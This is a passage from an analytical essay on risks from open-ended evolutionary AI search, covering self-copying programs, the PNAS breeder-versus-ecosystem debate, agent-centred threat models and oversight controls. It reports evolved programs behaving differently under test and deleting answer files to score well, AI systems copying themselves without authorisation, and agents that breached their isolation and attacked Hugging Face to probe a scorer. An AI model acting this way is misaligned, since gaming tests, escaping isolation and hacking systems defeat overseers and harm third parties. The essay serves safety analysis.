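Self-copying and problem-solving evolved together. The earliest self-copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later ones used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left space for calculation. When the researchers removed that instruction and similar ones from the language, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. Removing the instructions slowed the evolution of self-copying but did not prevent it, just as disabling a robot arm's gripper had not stopped the arm from picking up a box.

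Some programs also came to behave differently during the test. The researchers had reduced a successful program's chance to interact in proportion to how long it ran during testing. During tests, one processor register held the input, which was non-zero 15 times out of 16, but during interactions it always held zero. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to stop early only when the register was not zero. Unlike Ofria's organisms, which also responded to the conditions of a test, these programs were not evading anything, since they still had to calculate the right answer.

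In a control experiment, the system copied programs itself, and it solved more of the harder tasks. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests an engineer who only wants a problem solved may do better by not letting programs control their own copying.

### Language models make code less brittle

In Digital Red Queen, Kumar and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to propose mutations to evolving programs called warriors. The warriors the model wrote without any evolution beat an average of 1.7 per cent of 294 human-written opponents. The researchers then evolved a specialist against each opponent for 1,000 steps, and together these specialists beat 89.1 per cent of the opponents.

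On its own, the average specialist could beat or tie only 27.9 per cent of the opponents. Warriors became more general when each new one had to fight all the earlier champions. One example beats about 80 per cent of the human-written warriors.

Some warriors copy themselves around the simulated memory during a battle, but the search program selects which ones have descendants in the next round, using a scoring rule that people wrote. The contest is therefore a form of breeding. The warriors' code also can't run outside the simulator. However, the language model's knowledge of working code weakens Ray's second barrier, brittleness, which protected people only while variation was mostly blind.

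### Breeders and ecosystems

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied this kind of reasoning to commercial AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) recounts his argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. Hendrycks thinks competition between AI companies already provides the selection.

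The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025 with *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that the development of AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they regard evolution as less Darwinian the more people direct it with foresight. They compare AI with domesticated animals and argue that companies and customers can select for docility and obedience, so even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish systems. They also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs competing and reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

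*Evolvable AI*, published by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, distinguishes two settings. In a *breeder setting*, people impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem setting*, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystem settings reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

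The experiments described so far fall at different points between the two.

| System | What makes the copies | What decides which programs spread |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A search program | A rule that people wrote, based partly on benchmark scores |
| Digital Red Queen | A search program | The results of battles that people set up |
| The soup with polynomial tasks | The programs themselves | Success at copying, helped by passing a test that people wrote |
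| Tierra | The programs themselves | Success at copying in a shared memory |

People have some influence even in the last row. Ray could make selection favour large or small programs by changing how much processor time each received. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) think it will be hard to base regulation on this distinction until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

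### Are people still choosing?

Boudry replied in PNAS in July that the April paper had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous form of evolution. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* sets out his case in more detail. Müller and colleagues had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI development is edging closer to an ecosystem setting. Boudry points out that people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which of the system's coding agents have offspring, and that none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment.

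He is right about where that system belongs. But people can choose the selection pressure and still get traits they don't want. One of the agents got a perfect score because its parent had removed the markers that revealed fake tool calls. The researchers could discard that agent because they controlled the copying. That control is the protection a breeder setting offers, but it doesn't guarantee that the researchers will notice unwanted traits.

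Müller and colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. When companies publish their models' weights, anyone can copy and alter them cheaply, and many users, hobbyists and competitors do the selecting. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Dogs and medieval crops came from many people making separate and often unconscious choices, and he thinks varied preferences make it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish in the same way.

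People's varied preferences can cancel out only where they differ. A program leaves copies only if people keep copying it, so a trait that makes almost anyone more likely to copy it can spread whatever else they want from the program. Müller and colleagues write that platforms may select for traits such as engagement and the evasion of filters, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry accepts that such selection may do social harm, but he compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes, where the harm comes from the human wish for profit. His comparison is a good reason not to call the process blind evolution, but it does not make the harm smaller or show whether the people selecting for engagement know what else they are selecting for.

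The two sides also disagree about intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, contrasts cattle with AI in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, its announcement of the April paper. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect how well people could control them, whereas developers select AI for greater cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape.

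Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for decades, and they now far outplay the best grandmasters without having become any harder to control. This shows that great ability in one area need not bring a drive to dominate, but it is much weaker evidence about systems that write software and use other computers, because a chess program can only make legal moves.

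*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) bases its main argument against trusting breeders on the limits of testing. As AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. A disaster that happens once in a million uses would probably not show up in a trial of 10,000, but would happen about 100 times in 100 million uses after release. The argument applies to any complicated product, evolved or not, though evolution can make the problem worse by favouring whatever passes the test, as it did with Ofria's organisms.

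### What the biological comparisons can bear

Müller and colleagues use the rabies virus to show that something can be dangerous without being intelligent. The virus has no mind, yet it has evolved to manipulate and exploit mammals, including people. So a self-copying program need not be cleverer than its victims to harm them. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on ethics, similarly argues that evolving physical robots could do significant harm with only an animal's intelligence, because of their bodies and their numbers.

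The rabies example doesn't show how soon a program might evolve such an ability, and the virus has had a very long time to adapt to living hosts. The institute argues more generally that an efficient self-replicating AI system will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive, because AI and humanity share them. The claim that this will eventually happen needs more support. In Tierra, parasites that multiplied too far ran short of hosts and declined, and Boudry observes that real parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A program that depends on people to maintain its computers might also decline if it disrupted their work. But this limit protects the host population without protecting every member, so the program could do a great deal of damage before it declined.

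Bacteria that survive an antibiotic pass on whatever helped them survive it. Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape control.

Suppose a million copies of a program are running, and 100 of them carry a change that gives each a 50 per cent chance of surviving a clean-up tool. The tool removes 99.9 per cent of the others, leaving about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 changed ones. The changed copies have gone from 0.01 per cent of the total to nearly 5 per cent. If the survivors multiply back to a million and the tool runs again, about 96 per cent of the remaining copies will carry the change.

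The argument works only if some copies already differ in a useful way and the survivors have time to multiply. Computers normally copy files exactly, which leaves no differences for selection to act on. If the tool had run again immediately, it would have left about one ordinary copy and 25 changed ones, and several more runs would probably have removed them all. Imperfect control favours copies that can escape it, but it can still remove every copy if it is fast enough. People eradicated smallpox without a perfect method, although Boudry notes that it is the only human infectious disease they have eradicated.

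Domestic animals that go feral can keep some of the traits people bred into them. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs are less hostile to humans than wolves are because they descend from animals that people selected, and that any feral AI would also start from systems bred for docility. That inheritance might keep the AI docile for a while, but it would not be permanent. Once people stop choosing the parents, nothing maintains docility unless it also helps the programs leave copies.

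Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing thing to feral AI. Some already alter their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have kept up with them for decades and prevented a true catastrophe. He expects a similar arms race against feral AI, with well-behaved AI systems helping the defenders.

The record of computer viruses is evidence that people can respond quickly to programs that spread. It is weaker evidence about evolution, because virus writers produce most of the important innovations. Even when a virus scrambles its code to look different, it is using a disguise that its author built in. Ray thought that viruses were unlikely to evolve because machine code breaks so easily when changed. If language models can rewrite code without breaking it, decades of experience with viruses are a weaker guide to what comes next.

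### How quickly could copies adapt?

Biological evolution mostly has to wait for useful random mutations, but software does not. Müller and colleagues expect evolving AI to pass on traits acquired during use and to improve itself by design. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria that acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model could similarly work out what it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that does it. Such a system would be choosing code for its expected effects, so the resulting danger would involve an agent. Programs could exchange code by accident without any agent being involved.

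Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, provide a mathematical model of the difference in speed. Each member of a lineage takes one of two actions, a or b. In every generation, only one of the actions works, and those who took the other leave no offspring. If a works with probability p, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share p of its members take a. A lineage in which the share is f instead loses this much growth per generation:

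p × log(p/f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If action a works 80 per cent of the time but only half the lineage takes it, the loss is about 0.19 per generation. After ten generations, the lineage will typically be about a seventh of the size of one that splits 80 to 20. This loss affects which lineage becomes common even if no one measures it.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways of reducing it. In Darwinian evolution, members keep the behaviour they inherit, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. In Lamarckian evolution, members pass on what they learn. In agent-directed evolution, they also generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution the slowest. Trying more variants always helps, though much less on hard problems than on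 easy ones.

The importance of the order changes when the evaluator is wrong. If it wrongly treats an even split as ideal, agents that try more variants reach that split sooner while their measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection on actual outcomes can eventually correct the mistake, though perhaps slowly. But "correct" in this model means whatever makes the population grow, so the correction would not reassure people who wanted something else from it.

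The model assumes that the three mechanisms already exist and does not predict when AI systems will begin to evolve outside human control. But it suggests that the slow pace of biological evolution is a poor guide to how much time people would have to respond.

### How near is uncontrolled evolution?

All sides in the PNAS debate accept that uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how bad it would be. Hendrycks holds that competition between companies already amounts to Darwinian selection. Müller and colleagues think AI is approaching an ecosystem setting, while Boudry thinks current methods are not bringing it close to one. Szathmáry warns that evolving AI could replace or dominate humans, whereas Boudry expects a long arms race that neither side wins permanently.

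The July reply contains two kinds of argument for urgency. The first is based on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues conclude that people should address the risks according to the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. This may be good advice, but it is not evidence about timing. The second is that several experts share an intuition that regulators should act immediately, which is not strong evidence about timing.

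The other argument is that AI systems can already copy themselves. Müller and colleagues report that current systems have done so without explicit prompting, and have also done so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, though not yet as a result of evolution. This weakens any reassurance that AI systems can't reproduce unless people copy them. To form an ecosystem, the copies would also have to keep finding computers to run on, pass on useful differences and survive attempts to remove them. None of the evidence in the debate shows a population of AI systems doing all of this outside human control.

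Müller and colleagues warned of a coming "Wuhan moment" for evolving AI. Boudry objects that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in animals for a very long time, whereas people have bred AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues reply that they made the comparison because people knew the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic, and stricter regulation could have restricted those routes.

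Boudry himself finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral after being released accidentally or deliberately, and he thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating AI agents outright.

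## Do threat models built around agents miss this risk?

The ban Boudry has in mind covers self-replicating agents. A law worded that way might not apply to a program like the 45-instruction parasite in Tierra, which copied itself without choosing anything for its effects. Much of the writing about AI catastrophe also focuses on agents. In an agent-centred threat model, the harm comes from a system pursuing its own goals, so people who rely on such models may overlook a danger from a system without goals.

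### The argument about agents

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that capable agents with very different goals would want many of the same things as means to those goals. Ecoffet and colleagues recall the standard illustration, not meant as a forecast, of a superintelligent system that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. It has a reason to seize the planet's resources, because it can turn them into paperclips, and to stay switched on, because otherwise it would make fewer. It may understand that paperclips are trivial, but that doesn't change its goal.

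Instrumental convergence is the claim that capable agents will tend to share instrumental goals, which are goals that help with almost any other goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) list self-preservation, self-improvement, and greater knowledge of and control over one's surroundings as examples.

1. People build a very capable system that makes plans in order to reach goals.
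2. Its goals differ from what the builders wanted, because they specified the wrong goal or because training produced a different one.
3. Staying switched on and gaining power would help it reach almost any such goal.
4. It therefore seeks power, and deceives or resists people who could stop it.
5. It is capable enough to succeed, and people lose control permanently.

Other writers have complained that the case for catastrophe has shifted over the years. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), agrees that it has shifted somewhat but thinks the basic argument has stayed fairly constant. That argument is that advanced agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were problematic, might have default incentives to disempower humans.

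The steps of this argument only partly apply to a novelty search for robot gaits. The search may find gaits that no engineer would have thought of, but it makes no plans. Its selection rule can differ from what the designers hoped to get, which is a counterpart to the worry about wrong goals. The remaining steps do not apply, because the search does not try to keep itself running. It therefore has no reason to seek power or deceive anyone, and nobody loses control to it.

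This also affects how far a failure can go. Bengio and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the best way for an agent to maximise reward, where feasible, is to take over the reward mechanism and then protect itself. One evolved program got full marks by deleting the answer files. An agent that did the same would have had a reason to stop the researchers from restoring them. The repair search had no such reason, and the researchers could fix the scoring and start again.

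Selection can produce convergent tendencies, such as resisting removal, without any goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) allows that systems can acquire such tendencies as what he calls tropisms, a word that usually describes how plants grow towards light. He distinguishes a system with tropisms from an agent with a will. Programs that copy themselves may come to resist removal because the ones that were easy to remove are gone. The two sides in the PNAS debate disagree about this possibility, which requires copying as well as search.

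### What would a test for bad motives find?

If you expect a catastrophe to follow the five steps, you will look for what those steps require. Bengio and colleagues discuss deception, persuasion, hacking, long-term planning and collusion as the things that would make a loss of control dangerous. Even a thorough search of the hospital's dosing code for these could find nothing. The code deceives nobody, has no plans and stops when someone presses stop, but the examiner still wouldn't know what dose it gives to an unusual patient.

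A plan for shutting down the search would be no better. The engineers could switch it off instantly and without resistance, but the faulty code would already be on the pumps.

Looking for motives can be unhelpful even when there is an agent. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's email. The user had told it to ask before acting, but the software discarded this instruction when it compressed the agent's overloaded memory. The user could not stop the agent remotely. The agent was still pursuing its task, so its goal partly explains what happened, but it had no hostile aim.

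These examples show that passing a test for deception is evidence about a particular kind of danger, and that someone could easily take it as evidence about other dangers too. They are not an argument against running the tests.

### Does removing the agent remove the danger?

The same mistake is possible with proposals to make AI safe by not building agents. Two of the most developed, Drexler's and that of Bengio and colleagues, discuss the remaining risks more carefully than a short summary would suggest.

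Drexler argues that people could build a wide range of AI services, each doing a particular job such as translating a text or designing a part, instead of putting all of an AI system's abilities into a single agent with its own aims. One service would develop new services, so AI could help to improve AI without anything that resembles a mind rewriting itself. Drexler still expects some services to be agents, but he regards them as products and not as what drives progress. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he writes that he thinks this abstract model fits reality quite well, although language models have turned out unlike anything he had anticipated.

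In a chapter of the 2019 report titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks", Drexler warns that services could help people build dangerous agents and empower people who already mean harm. They could also disrupt jobs, privacy or military security without anyone intending damage. He expects enormous scope for systems that "please the people they harm", such as addictive games. He adds that linked services might begin to behave like an agent, and that there is no sharp boundary between rational planning and "reactive behaviors shaped by blind evolution".

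Drexler is far from claiming that a world without powerful agents would be safe. But the chapter's list has no separate entry for a service that does its job wrongly in a way its tests don't reveal, as the dosing code does. Drexler may have thought this too ordinary to mention, since engineers have always had to deal with faulty products. An open-ended search makes it less ordinary because it produces far more designs than engineers do, and stranger ones.

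Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system meant to understand the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories that might explain the available data, and another answers questions by averaging the predictions of those theories, giving more weight to simple ones that fit. Bengio and colleagues say agency depends on three things, each a matter of degree: intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would therefore deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk.

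That claim is about losing control. They say that people could misuse a Scientist AI to design biological weapons, improve explosives or write propaganda for particular groups of voters. They propose a guardrail, a second copy of the system that estimates the probability that an answer will do harm and withholds the answer if that probability is too high. They also stress that technical measures alone can't deal with these risks and that laws and treaties will be necessary.

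One of their safeguards shows that removing agency can help guard against hidden agendas without guarding against dangerous knowledge. A theory might contain a hidden agenda, but an agenda takes extra information to write down, and the system halves a theory's initial probability for each extra bit. Ten bits of hidden instructions would make the theory 1,024 times less probable at the outset. The system doesn't penalize a theory in this way for being dangerous to know. If two common chemicals make a poisonous gas, the theory that predicts this may be short and correct, and a good scientist, human or artificial, should believe it.

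### A scientist in a loop

Bengio and colleagues also want their system to choose experiments. People would carry them out, the results would change the probabilities of the theories, and the system would propose more. This cycle is a search process that favours the experiments expected to be most informative, so it has something in common with novelty search.

Suppose one theory predicts that a new compound is poisonous and another that it is harmless. If both are equally likely, a decisive experiment yields one bit of information, the maximum for a yes-or-no result. But with a 50 per cent chance of poison, the guardrail would presumably forbid any experiment that exposed people to the compound. If the chance of poison is only 1 per cent, the same experiment yields about 0.08 bits on average. So a cautious guardrail would block the most informative experiment about a hazard, and the proposal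 includes a guardrail for this purpose.

Protecting against a theory that the system has never generated is harder. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. You can make intelligent guesses from the mountains you have climbed, but unless you visit every spot, you can't be sure you have found them all. The physicists at Castle Bravo had this problem, and a guardrail that averaged over their theories would also have been wrong about the second lithium isotope.

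The other difficulty is that an evolutionary search has to carry information from one question to the next, while Scientist AI is meant to start afresh each time so that it can't build up a picture of its own situation or pursue an aim across questions. Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could turn it into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question. AlphaEvolve already gives its language model this kind of feedback. Putting a memoryless, non-agentic model into such a loop would remove one of the main reasons for calling it safe.

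Bengio and colleagues concede that asking their system for plans of action could bring back the dangers of instrumental goals, even though nobody rewards the system for results. They propose further safeguards, including asking questions about an imaginary world in which the system's answers have no effect. This may prevent the system from shaping its answers to influence people, but a dangerous design it produces would be just as dangerous to build.

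### Older warnings that need no agent

So far, a focus on agents seems to leave out a lot. The counterargument is that people who worry about AI agents have been writing about mindless search for years.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the suggestion to build AI tools instead of agents. He answers that a sufficiently powerful search for solutions might return one that satisfies the formal criterion in a radically unintended way. Managing the search might also require so much intelligence that the software running it would begin to resemble an agent. He uses evolved circuits, including the oscillator that turned out to be a radio, to show how strange the products of blind search can be.

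Eliezer Yudkowsky had already imagined a device with no mind in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The Outcome Pump contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. You can also make the probability of a reset depend on the outcome. If the chance of a reset is 99 per cent when a coin lands heads and 1 per cent when it lands tails, you will see tails 99 times as often as heads.

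In the story, your mother is trapped in a burning building. You set the pump to favour futures in which she is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you add a rule against explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The pump kills her without wanting to, because an explosion is one way to move a person quickly and the setting did not include her survival.

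Suppose a rescue by a firefighter has a 1 in 100 chance of happening and an explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The firefighter would carry her a short distance, so the pump keeps that future once in a million times. An explosion would throw her much farther, so the pump keeps that future once in 100 times. Multiplying each pair of probabilities shows that the pump makes the explosion ten times as likely as the rescue, although it started out a thousand times less likely. Evolutionary algorithms with a fixed score also make rare candidates common, but they do so by copying them over many rounds instead of resetting time.

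Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that the example is not about AI. He wrote it to show how much information it takes to describe what people value, and he concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". For most searches, this is too strong, because how much an evaluator must cover depends on what the candidates can do. A program that tunes dosing code can affect the dose and perhaps the speed of the pump. Its evaluator has to get the doses right for every patient, which is hard, but it doesn't need to cover whether saving a person justifies the death of the family dog, a question Yudkowsky raises about his example.

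The pump also requires a wish, so it illustrates optimising a fixed score better than it illustrates open-ended search. A different pump could favour any future unlike those before it. It would not select for your mother's distance from the building, but it would produce some disasters, because disasters differ from ordinary days.

### Is the danger in the plan?

Rob Bensinger takes the argument further in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He calls it a misconception that AI with human-level scientific ability would be dangerous because of something murky about agents or self-awareness. He thinks the danger is in the plans, meaning sequences of actions that push the world towards a state that is very hard to reach.

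Suppose a plan is picked at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with a plan's length affecting its chance of selection. If you knew only that the plan would achieve some enormously ambitious goal, such as inventing fast software copies of human brains, Bensinger thinks that pressing a button to carry it out would very probably kill everyone. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* explains that the goal is so hard that a successful plan will usually involve gaining a great deal of knowledge along the way.

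This argument locates instrumental convergence in the plan rather than in the agent's motives. Steps that help with almost any difficult goal will appear in most plans that achieve one, whether a planner chose them or a mindless search found them. If the argument works, a search without goals can return a plan for seizing power, and the third of the five steps still holds.

The argument applies less clearly to searches that people actually run. None of them draws plans at random from everything anyone could write. A language model proposes plans that resemble human ones, and people usually reject plans that involve killing everyone. An evolutionary search makes small changes to plans it already has. Either could still produce a terrible plan, but the chance depends on where the search starts and how it varies its candidates, neither of which matters in a random draw. The condition that the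 plan succeeds is also very hard to meet. A search can select for success only if something tests for it, and the only ways to test a plan to transform the world are to run it in a very good simulator or to carry it out.

Many dangerous artefacts also fall outside Bensinger's definition of a plan. A molecule doesn't gather knowledge or resources, and the dosing code doesn't push the world towards a remote state. The argument from plans covers the most ambitious searches but not the more ordinary products that engineers are likely to install.

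### Accidents, misuse and society at large

AI safety has other categories for those products. Ecoffet and colleagues use a 2018 scheme that divides the field's problems into specification, robustness and assurance. A specification problem arises when the behaviour that gets a good score differs from what people wanted, as when a robot vacuum cleaner punctures its own bag so that it can keep collecting the same dirt. A robustness problem arises when conditions change, as when the cleaner breaks a vase because its training included no vases. Assurance is about whether people can understand a system and keep control of it.

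Nothing in the first category requires an agent, even though the usual examples are robots. The 20-metre lens and the dosing code are both specification problems. A specialist in such problems would probably ask which patients the tests left out.

Discussions of misuse cover people who want to do harm with hazardous designs. They apply well to the drug company's toxic molecules but poorly to the hospital's engineer, because the engineer has good intentions.

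Accounts of structural risk look at how institutions and markets respond to AI, so they don't require a single malicious actor. In 2021, Andrew Critch described a web of automated companies that trade with one another and gradually use up resources people need to live, although none of them set out to harm anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation, and that this dependence could fade as AI takes over the work. On a smaller scale, Sheth and colleagues warn that components with harmless incentives can together settle into harmful patterns.

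These accounts can explain why every hospital in a country might adopt the same unexamined code. A hospital that took an extra year to check it would fall behind the others. But the accounts are little help in finding the fault in the code, and they still involve agents, even if they don't require a single powerful one. Critch's companies pursue production targets, although no single company is to blame.

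### Who studies open-ended search without agents?

Two papers on the safety of open-ended search also focus mainly on agents. Ecoffet and colleagues limit their paper to searches that produce agents. Sheth and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that act, although they give the example of discoveries that enable dangerous pathogens.

Hughes and colleagues say that work on open-endedness will be essential to the safe use of increasingly general and autonomous AI. Their two leading examples are AlphaGo and AdA, an agent that learned to play games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

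There are good reasons to emphasize agents, since an agent can look for ways around an obstacle and use what a search has found. But as a result, the literature on open-endedness and safety mostly treats novelty as an addition to the usual worry about agents. The best evidence on hazards without agents comes from research on fuzzing, drug discovery and faulty fitness functions.

### What has actually gone wrong?

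The most serious documented AI incident of 2026 fits threat models built around agents well. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot".

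Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible to complete as intended, but they still tried to get a passing score. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The agents already had a way to produce the answers their tasks required, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained those answers legitimately. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not built that check into the scorer, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

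A plain evolutionary search could hardly have failed in this way, because selection responds to what the evaluator does, and a check that doesn't exist changes no candidate's score. The agents responded to an evaluator they had imagined. Some also risked their own success in experiments to gather information for the others, and a search that keeps whatever scores well would have tended to discard them. Explaining the attack requires mentioning what the agents believed and wanted, so it counts as danger from agents by the test set out at the beginning.

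No known harm from an agentless search comes close to the harms that agent-based threat models describe. The documented damage includes some deleted files and a few crashed programs. Fuzzers have found many thousands of security flaws, but mostly for people who wanted to fix them. Anyone dividing a limited safety budget today has good reason to spend most of it on agents.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks, though, because harm from a search is easier to miss. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, so investigators could see that something extraordinary had happened and ask why. A search that tries random mutations leaves scores and candidates but no reasoning. If evolved dosing code killed a patient, the hospital would probably record a software fault, and the death might never appear on a list of AI incidents. A number of small harms could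 go unnoticed this way, but a catastrophe would be much harder to miss. The absence of one is therefore real evidence, although so far people have mostly run such searches in simulators and laboratories.

### Where the gaps are

Together, the existing threat models cover most of the ways an open-ended search could do harm. An organisation that uses only the agent-centred model has a serious gap in its coverage. If it uses them all, it will still miss hazards in features nobody thought to measure, and it may not know who is responsible for a hazard that does not clearly belong to any one model.

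| Hazard | Account most likely to catch it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| A search produces an agent with goals of its own | Agent-centred threat models | Harm from an agent that has no bad aim, such as the one that lost its instruction |
| A search returns a plan that gathers power on the way to its result | The argument from plans | Artefacts that aren't plans, such as molecules and dosing code |
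| A faulty artefact passes its tests, and someone installs it in good faith | Work on specification problems | Faults in cases that the tests leave out and nobody thinks to add |
| A candidate does damage while the search is testing it | Work on safe exploration, which aims to let systems learn without disastrous trials | Candidates unlike any earlier ones, whose effects are hardest to predict |
| Someone uses a hazardous design to do harm | Misuse models | Hazards that a well-meaning group publishes without recognising them |
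| A product copies itself outside human control | Agent-centred models if it plans, evolutionary ones if it does not | Simple self-copying programs that safety rules for agents leave out |
| Many artefacts, each safe alone, cause harm together | Accounts of structural risk | Which combination will fail, and who should have checked it |

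## What would oversight of open-ended search require?

Suppose the hospital knows about these hazards and still wants faster dosing code. It sets up a loop in which a language model proposes a change, a simulator runs the new version, an evaluator scores it, and an archive keeps the better versions as parents. When the run ends, an engineer installs the best version. The hospital can put a control at each of these five steps, but no single control covers everything that could go wrong.

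### Five places to put a control

Engineers can limit what the language model is allowed to change. If it can rewrite the code that schedules the calculations but not the dose formula, no version can contain a new error in the formula, even one the tests would miss. But the software has to enforce the limit, and OpenEvolve did not enforce its markers for protected code. The hospital also gives up any improvement the search might have found in the formula.

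Engineers can control where candidates run. On a computer with no network connection and no pumps attached, a candidate that deletes files can delete only copies. This protects people even if nobody recognises the candidate as dangerous, but only while the search is running. It does nothing about a fault that appears only after the code is installed on the pumps.

The evaluator can reject candidates as well as score them. For example, it might reject any version that ever calculates more than the maximum safe dose for a patient's weight. A penalty would be weaker. If a shortcut loses a version 10 points for calculating an overdose but gains it 12 points for speed, selection still favours the shortcut.

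The archive determines which candidates have descendants. If engineers find a fault in one version and decide not to install it, its offspring may still carry the fault. They also need to remove that version from the archive and check its descendants, so the archive has to record each candidate's parents.

Finally, someone decides what leaves the system. The hospital can have a separate team test the winning version, install it on one ward first, and keep the old code ready. These ordinary engineering practices work the same way whether a person or a search wrote the code. This is also the last chance to stop a hazard before release. The hospital can withdraw its program later, but some releases are permanent, such as a company's recipe that strangers have already copied.

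### Finding good things without trying bad ones

Selective discovery, the idea of finding good candidates without ever evaluating a catastrophic one, combines several of these controls. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a harder test than the one in which novelty search must never crash a robot into a wall. It is based on the experiment that used MAP-Elites to breed pictures. Given lists of wanted and unwanted categories, the search must find high-scoring pictures for every wanted category without ever finding one for an unwanted category. The designer controls the search mainly by choosing which cells to favor for breeding.

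Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that such a search might use relationships in meaning between categories. If pictures of rifles are unwanted, for instance, the search could avoid breeding from pictures of revolvers. This might not be enough, because in the original experiment the ancestors of a convincing picture often came from categories that seemed unrelated to it. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed the test in 2020 but did not run it, and nobody appears to have published a result on the version with pictures.

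In the closest experiment, Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022, *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*) had a simulated six-legged robot build up a collection of gaits while staying inside a circle with a two-metre radius. A quality-diversity search would normally return the robot to its starting point after every trial. Here each trial began where the last one had ended, as it would for a real robot with nobody to carry it back.

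Their program works as follows:

1. It tries some random gaits and uses the results to train a model that predicts where a gait will take the robot.
2. It breeds many new gaits using only the model's predictions.
3. It discards those that the model predicts would be unsafe from the robot's current position.
4. It runs the most promising of the rest, which in the main comparison meant the most novel one.
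5. It adds the result to the archive and retrains the model.
6. If the robot has left the circle, the program stops exploring and uses whichever known gait should do most to bring it back.

Lim and colleagues compared this with an ordinary quality-diversity search and with a search that used the predictive model but had no safety rule. They ran each method ten times, with 10,000 trials per run. When testing the two comparison methods, they returned the robot to the start whenever it strayed more than 50 centimetres outside the circle.

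| Method | Average steps outside the circle per run | Average returns to the start per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quality-diversity search | 908 | 54 |
| Predictive model, no safety rule | 1,040 | 114 |
| Predictive model with safety rule | 1 | 0 |

The safe search also collected slightly more gaits than the search that used the same model without a safety rule. It still failed the standard of never evaluating a bad candidate, because it took about ten steps outside the circle in 100,000 trials. The standard deviation was 2.8 steps, so most of these violations must have come from a few of the runs. A laboratory making viruses could not accept this failure rate, even though it is excellent for a robot stepping over a line.

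Rejecting only gaits that the model predicted would end outside the circle was noticeably less safe than also steering the robot towards the middle. Predictions are sometimes wrong, so a search that allows everything up to the edge will sometimes cross it.

The larger limitation is that Lim and colleagues gave the program a map with every hazard marked on it, and left dangers that aren't places to future work. The program also had to try random gaits before it could predict anything, so it couldn't screen its first trials for safety. If even one bad trial would be a disaster, the data for the first predictions has to come from somewhere else, such as a simulator or experiments on something less dangerous.

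### Putting a fence around novelty

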